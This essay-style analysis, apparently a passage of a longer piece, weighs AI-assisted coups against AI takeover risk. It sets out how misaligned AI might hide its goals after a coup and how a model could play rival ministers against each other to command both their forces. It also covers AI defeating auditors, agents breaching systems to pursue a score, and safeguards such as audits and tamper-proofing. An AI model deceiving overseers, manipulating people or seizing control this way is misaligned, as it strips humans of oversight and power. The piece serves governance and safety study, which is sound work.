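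Another participant in the discussion doubted that misaligned AI would show itself so soon. If it found it convenient to take over the United States through people, it might keep using them while it gathered more power. If a misaligned AI would hand power back eight times in ten, the chance that an AI that hands power back is misaligned is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%. That is barely below the initial 30%, so the plotter has learned almost nothing.

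The same participant also thought that a coup would be a sign that alignment in general had gone badly. Hardly anybody wants a coup, and some of the precautions against one, such as auditing models and protecting them from tampering, also protect against misaligned AI. A country that had neglected those precautions had probably neglected alignment too. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a country's AI is misaligned, and that the country would leave itself open to a coup 60% of the time if the AI is misaligned and 30% of the time if it is aligned. Learning that a coup was possible then raises the probability of misalignment from 30% to 46% (0.18 / 0.39), before anyone sees what the AI does with its power.

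| Chance that a misaligned AI hands power back | Chance the AI is misaligned, starting from 30% | Starting from 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% | 30% |
| 80% | 26% | 41% |
| 100% | 30% | 46% |

The neglect hardly matters if misaligned systems nearly always betray a plotter immediately, because a successful coup is then reassuring anyway. If they usually wait, the plotter should be more worried after succeeding than before he started.

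The main question is therefore how a misaligned system would behave just after the coup. It would probably still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a human leader would help it deal with other countries, so waiting looks sensible. It might also have a modest goal that a human ruler would not obstruct. The threat-ranking system in the example has no reason to govern as long as the president reads its reports. Both points favour a figure closer to eight in ten than to one in ten, at least for systems only somewhat more capable than people.

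Obedience becomes better evidence of alignment later, when the AI no longer needs the ruler and could remove him at little risk. But the evidence builds up slowly. If a system hiding its misalignment has a 5% chance of revealing itself each year, ten years without such a revelation would lower the probability of misalignment only from 26% to about 17%.

Finnveden accepted part of the objection and said that it raised a question of definition. If AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, and are using a leader who thinks he is in charge, that could count as either an AI takeover or a human one. If it is an AI takeover, his claim holds, because a genuine human takeover would rarely turn into one. If it is a human takeover, an AI takeover is quite likely to follow. He said the practical implications are the same under either definition. The puppet president lost control at some unidentifiable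 point between the coup and the order that went astray.

### The risk that an attempt adds

Attempting a coup with AI can be very dangerous even if the AI is probably safe after a successful one. Suppose somebody attempts such a coup in each of 100 countries, and the AI is misaligned in 30 of them. If misaligned systems hand power back one time in ten, the AI keeps power in 27 countries and the plotter seems to be in charge in the other 73. Only three of those 73 countries, about 4%, have misaligned AI.

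Suppose that nobody had attempted a coup in any of these countries. Engineers, courts and rival developers might have stopped 20 of the 30 misaligned systems, leaving ten AI takeovers. The coup attempts raise that number to 27, or to 30 if the three hidden systems also take over eventually. Finnveden made much the same point, arguing that successful human takeovers mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over, because they happen where the AI was aligned anyway.

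A plotter would also make his own AI more dangerous. The participant who disagreed with Finnveden suggested that plotters might train AI to hide its loyalties and defeat audits, put one company's systems into the army, deploy AI without proper safeguards, or follow an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it. Training AI to deceive auditors seems the most worrying, because the skill would serve a misaligned goal just as well as the plotter's. If such shortcuts raised the share of misaligned systems from 30% to 45%, AI would end up in control of as many as 45 of the hundred countries.

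Past coups give little reason to count on the risk of misalignment to deter would-be dictators. AI Futures Project suggests that it might, since a chief executive who tried to seize power would have to be unreasonably confident that his AI was loyal. But the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and only about half succeeded. People who accept roughly even odds of prison or death are unlikely to be put off by a 30% chance that their AI is misaligned, especially if the AI tells them the chance is much lower.

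### Divide and rule

A misaligned system could make the first approach, offering ambitious people a chance to increase their power and gaining influence itself each time one accepted. This is the strategy of divide and rule, and the usual analogy is the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztec empire. But many cities resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, and the independent state of Tlaxcala had been at war with them for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés, then allied with him. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, his local allies greatly outnumbered his Spaniards. Tlaxcala got revenge and some lasting privileges, but it also became part of an empire that Spain ruled for 300 years. By Cortés's own account, which some historians doubt, he had earlier held the emperor Moctezuma captive and governed through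 him, much as the system governs through its puppet president.

With AI, the story might involve two ministers in a shaky government whose advisers run on the same misaligned model.

1. The model tells the defence minister, accurately, that the interior minister is buying armed drones. He asks how to protect himself, and it recommends that he let it manage the army's communications.
2. It tells the interior minister, also accurately, that the army has new command software. She lets it coordinate her drones.
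3. Both ministers hide these arrangements from each other and from parliament, which would have objected.
4. After a year, neither can remove the model without being defenceless against the other.
5. The defence minister hears that his rival is about to move and strikes first. The model now commands the forces on both sides, so it can decide who wins and what the winner controls afterwards.

The model never has to lie, but it does need ministers who can build up private power unchecked. If parliament had to approve any change in who commands the drones, the interior minister could not have accepted the offer in secret. This is a good reason to think that ordinary anti-corruption rules and civilian control of the armed forces also protect against misaligned AI.

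Since long before AI, people who share a threat have gained from uniting, while the threat has gained from dividing them. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why. It focuses on disputes between people who worry about AI's present harms, such as artists losing their livelihoods, and people who worry about its future harms. Two ministers who distrust each other more than they distrust their AI systems are in a similar position.

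The analogy with Mexico has limits. Diplomacy does not explain the whole conquest, because a smallpox epidemic in 1520 also killed a great many people, including Moctezuma's successor. The Spaniards were also divided. The governor of Cuba sent a larger force that year to arrest Cortés, and Moctezuma made contact with its commander, but Cortés defeated the force and recruited most of its men. People might similarly play AI systems from different developers against one another, but they would have to understand the systems better than the Aztecs understood the Spaniards.

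### Whether a human takeover could prevent a worse one

Some people conclude, disturbingly, that a human takeover might be worth having if it ends the race to build advanced AI and that race causes most of the takeover risk from AI. They reason that a human dictatorship would be much less bad than an AI takeover.

Suppose an AI takeover would be a loss of 100 and a human takeover a loss of 10. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 30% likely, the expected loss is 30. If a human coup would certainly prevent the AI takeover, the loss would be only 10. On these assumptions, the coup is the better option for anyone who puts the risk of an AI takeover above 10%.

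The argument fails if the coup doesn't reliably prevent an AI takeover. If the probability of AI takeover after the coup is q, the expected loss is 100q + 10(1 − q), which is below 30 only when q is below about 22%. In the example of a hundred countries, attempted coups led to AI control 30% of the time, so their expected loss would be about 37.

It also assumes that a coup ends the race, although foreign rivals would remain. Finnveden replied that AI capable of winning a coup would already be very powerful, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards. He added that a leader who had seized his own country would probably be willing to do this, but conceded that the argument doesn't work if the race is close. The prospect of a coup might also make the race worse beforehand, because the winner could gain personal control of a country and the losers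 could end up under his rule.

The premise that a human dictator would be less bad than an AI in control is disputed. Davidson (2025) leans towards the opposite view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He argues that people who would seize power for themselves are more likely than others to be cruel, vengeful or self-obsessed, whereas developers put a lot of effort into training AI to be kind and honest. He also expects an AI able to take over to be more competent than a human ruler, and so less likely to make a catastrophic mistake.

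Davidson recognises that an AI takeover would mean alignment had failed, and that we know far less about the values of future AI than about human values. He also notes that developers increasingly train AI on tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards getting things done, not kindness. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were pursuing a score, which fits that worry better than his optimism. But the argument for pre-empting an AI takeover with a coup works only if a human takeover would be a small fraction as bad. If an AI takeover is a loss of 100 and a human takeover is a loss of 30 or more, someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 30% gains nothing from a coup, even one that works perfectly.

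### Better alignment, more useful henchmen

The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe a more general tension in *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025). Misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, but aligned AI is more useful to people who want to cause one. They argue that alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

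Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attempts a coup with AI, and that either the plotter or his AI ends up in control. If the AI has a 40% chance of being misaligned, the attempt adds a 4% risk of AI control and a 6% risk of dictatorship. Better training that cuts the chance of misalignment to 10% would change these risks to 1% and 9%. If plotters notice that AI has become more reliable and the chance of an attempt rises to 15%, the risks become 1.5% and 13.5%. Better alignment would still have reduced the risk of AI takeover, in coups and elsewhere, but it would also have more than doubled the risk of dictatorship.

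Training AI to refuse to help with coups could lower both risks, but only if the training works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on making systems robust against attempts to bypass their limits, on methods for controlling AI that may be misaligned, and above all on good governance.

Some safeguards clearly work against both plotters and misaligned AI, while others help with one at the expense of the other.

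| Safeguard | Risk of a coup | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of models, training data and training code | Lower | Lower |
| Security that stops anyone, including executives, from tampering with models | Lower | Lower |
| Disclosure of what AI can do and how companies use their computers | Lower | Probably lower |
| Several AI suppliers for the armed forces | Lower | Lower, if their systems have different faults |
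| Training AI to obey its principal more reliably | Higher | Lower |
| A single national AI project | Higher | Possibly lower |
| Giving many organisations access to the most capable models | Lower | Possibly higher |
| One official with the power to shut down any AI system | Higher | Lower |

Forethought recommends most of the safeguards that lower both risks. Securing models against tampering may be the most valuable, because the chief executive in the OpenBrain story and a misaligned Agent-3 would both need to retrain the next model without supervision. Requiring several people to approve every change to the training data would block both of them.

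Audits help more against secret loyalties than against unintended goals. An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty can ask who would benefit and test how the model behaves when that person's interests are at stake. An auditor looking for an unintended goal has no such person to build a test around. For this reason, AI Futures Project thinks that stopping insiders from making AI loyal to them would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Audits would still have to begin early, since Agent-5 defeated its auditors by being more capable than the AI they used.

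The shared safeguards could be easier to adopt because a government that doubted the danger of misaligned AI might still insist on audits to protect itself from a coup. Finnveden thought this would be a great benefit. He also warned that other measures against coups could increase the risk of AI takeover, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be ten times worse than a coup should check each measure separately.

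A leader could misuse the same fear of a coup to appoint his own allies to supervise the AI companies, and then control the audits himself. He would have more opportunity to make an AI system secretly loyal to him, and a misaligned system would have fewer independent people to deceive. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to power. It places more hope in safeguards that no single person can remove, such as limits built into the technology and oversight by more than one branch of government.

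AI Futures Project would go further and divide the monitoring of an AI company into many independent layers, so that no one person or AI system understood all of it. The chief executive in the story succeeded because Agent-3 understood the whole development process well enough to tell him which parts to switch off. Such secrecy would also make faults harder to repair, since engineers would not understand the whole system either.
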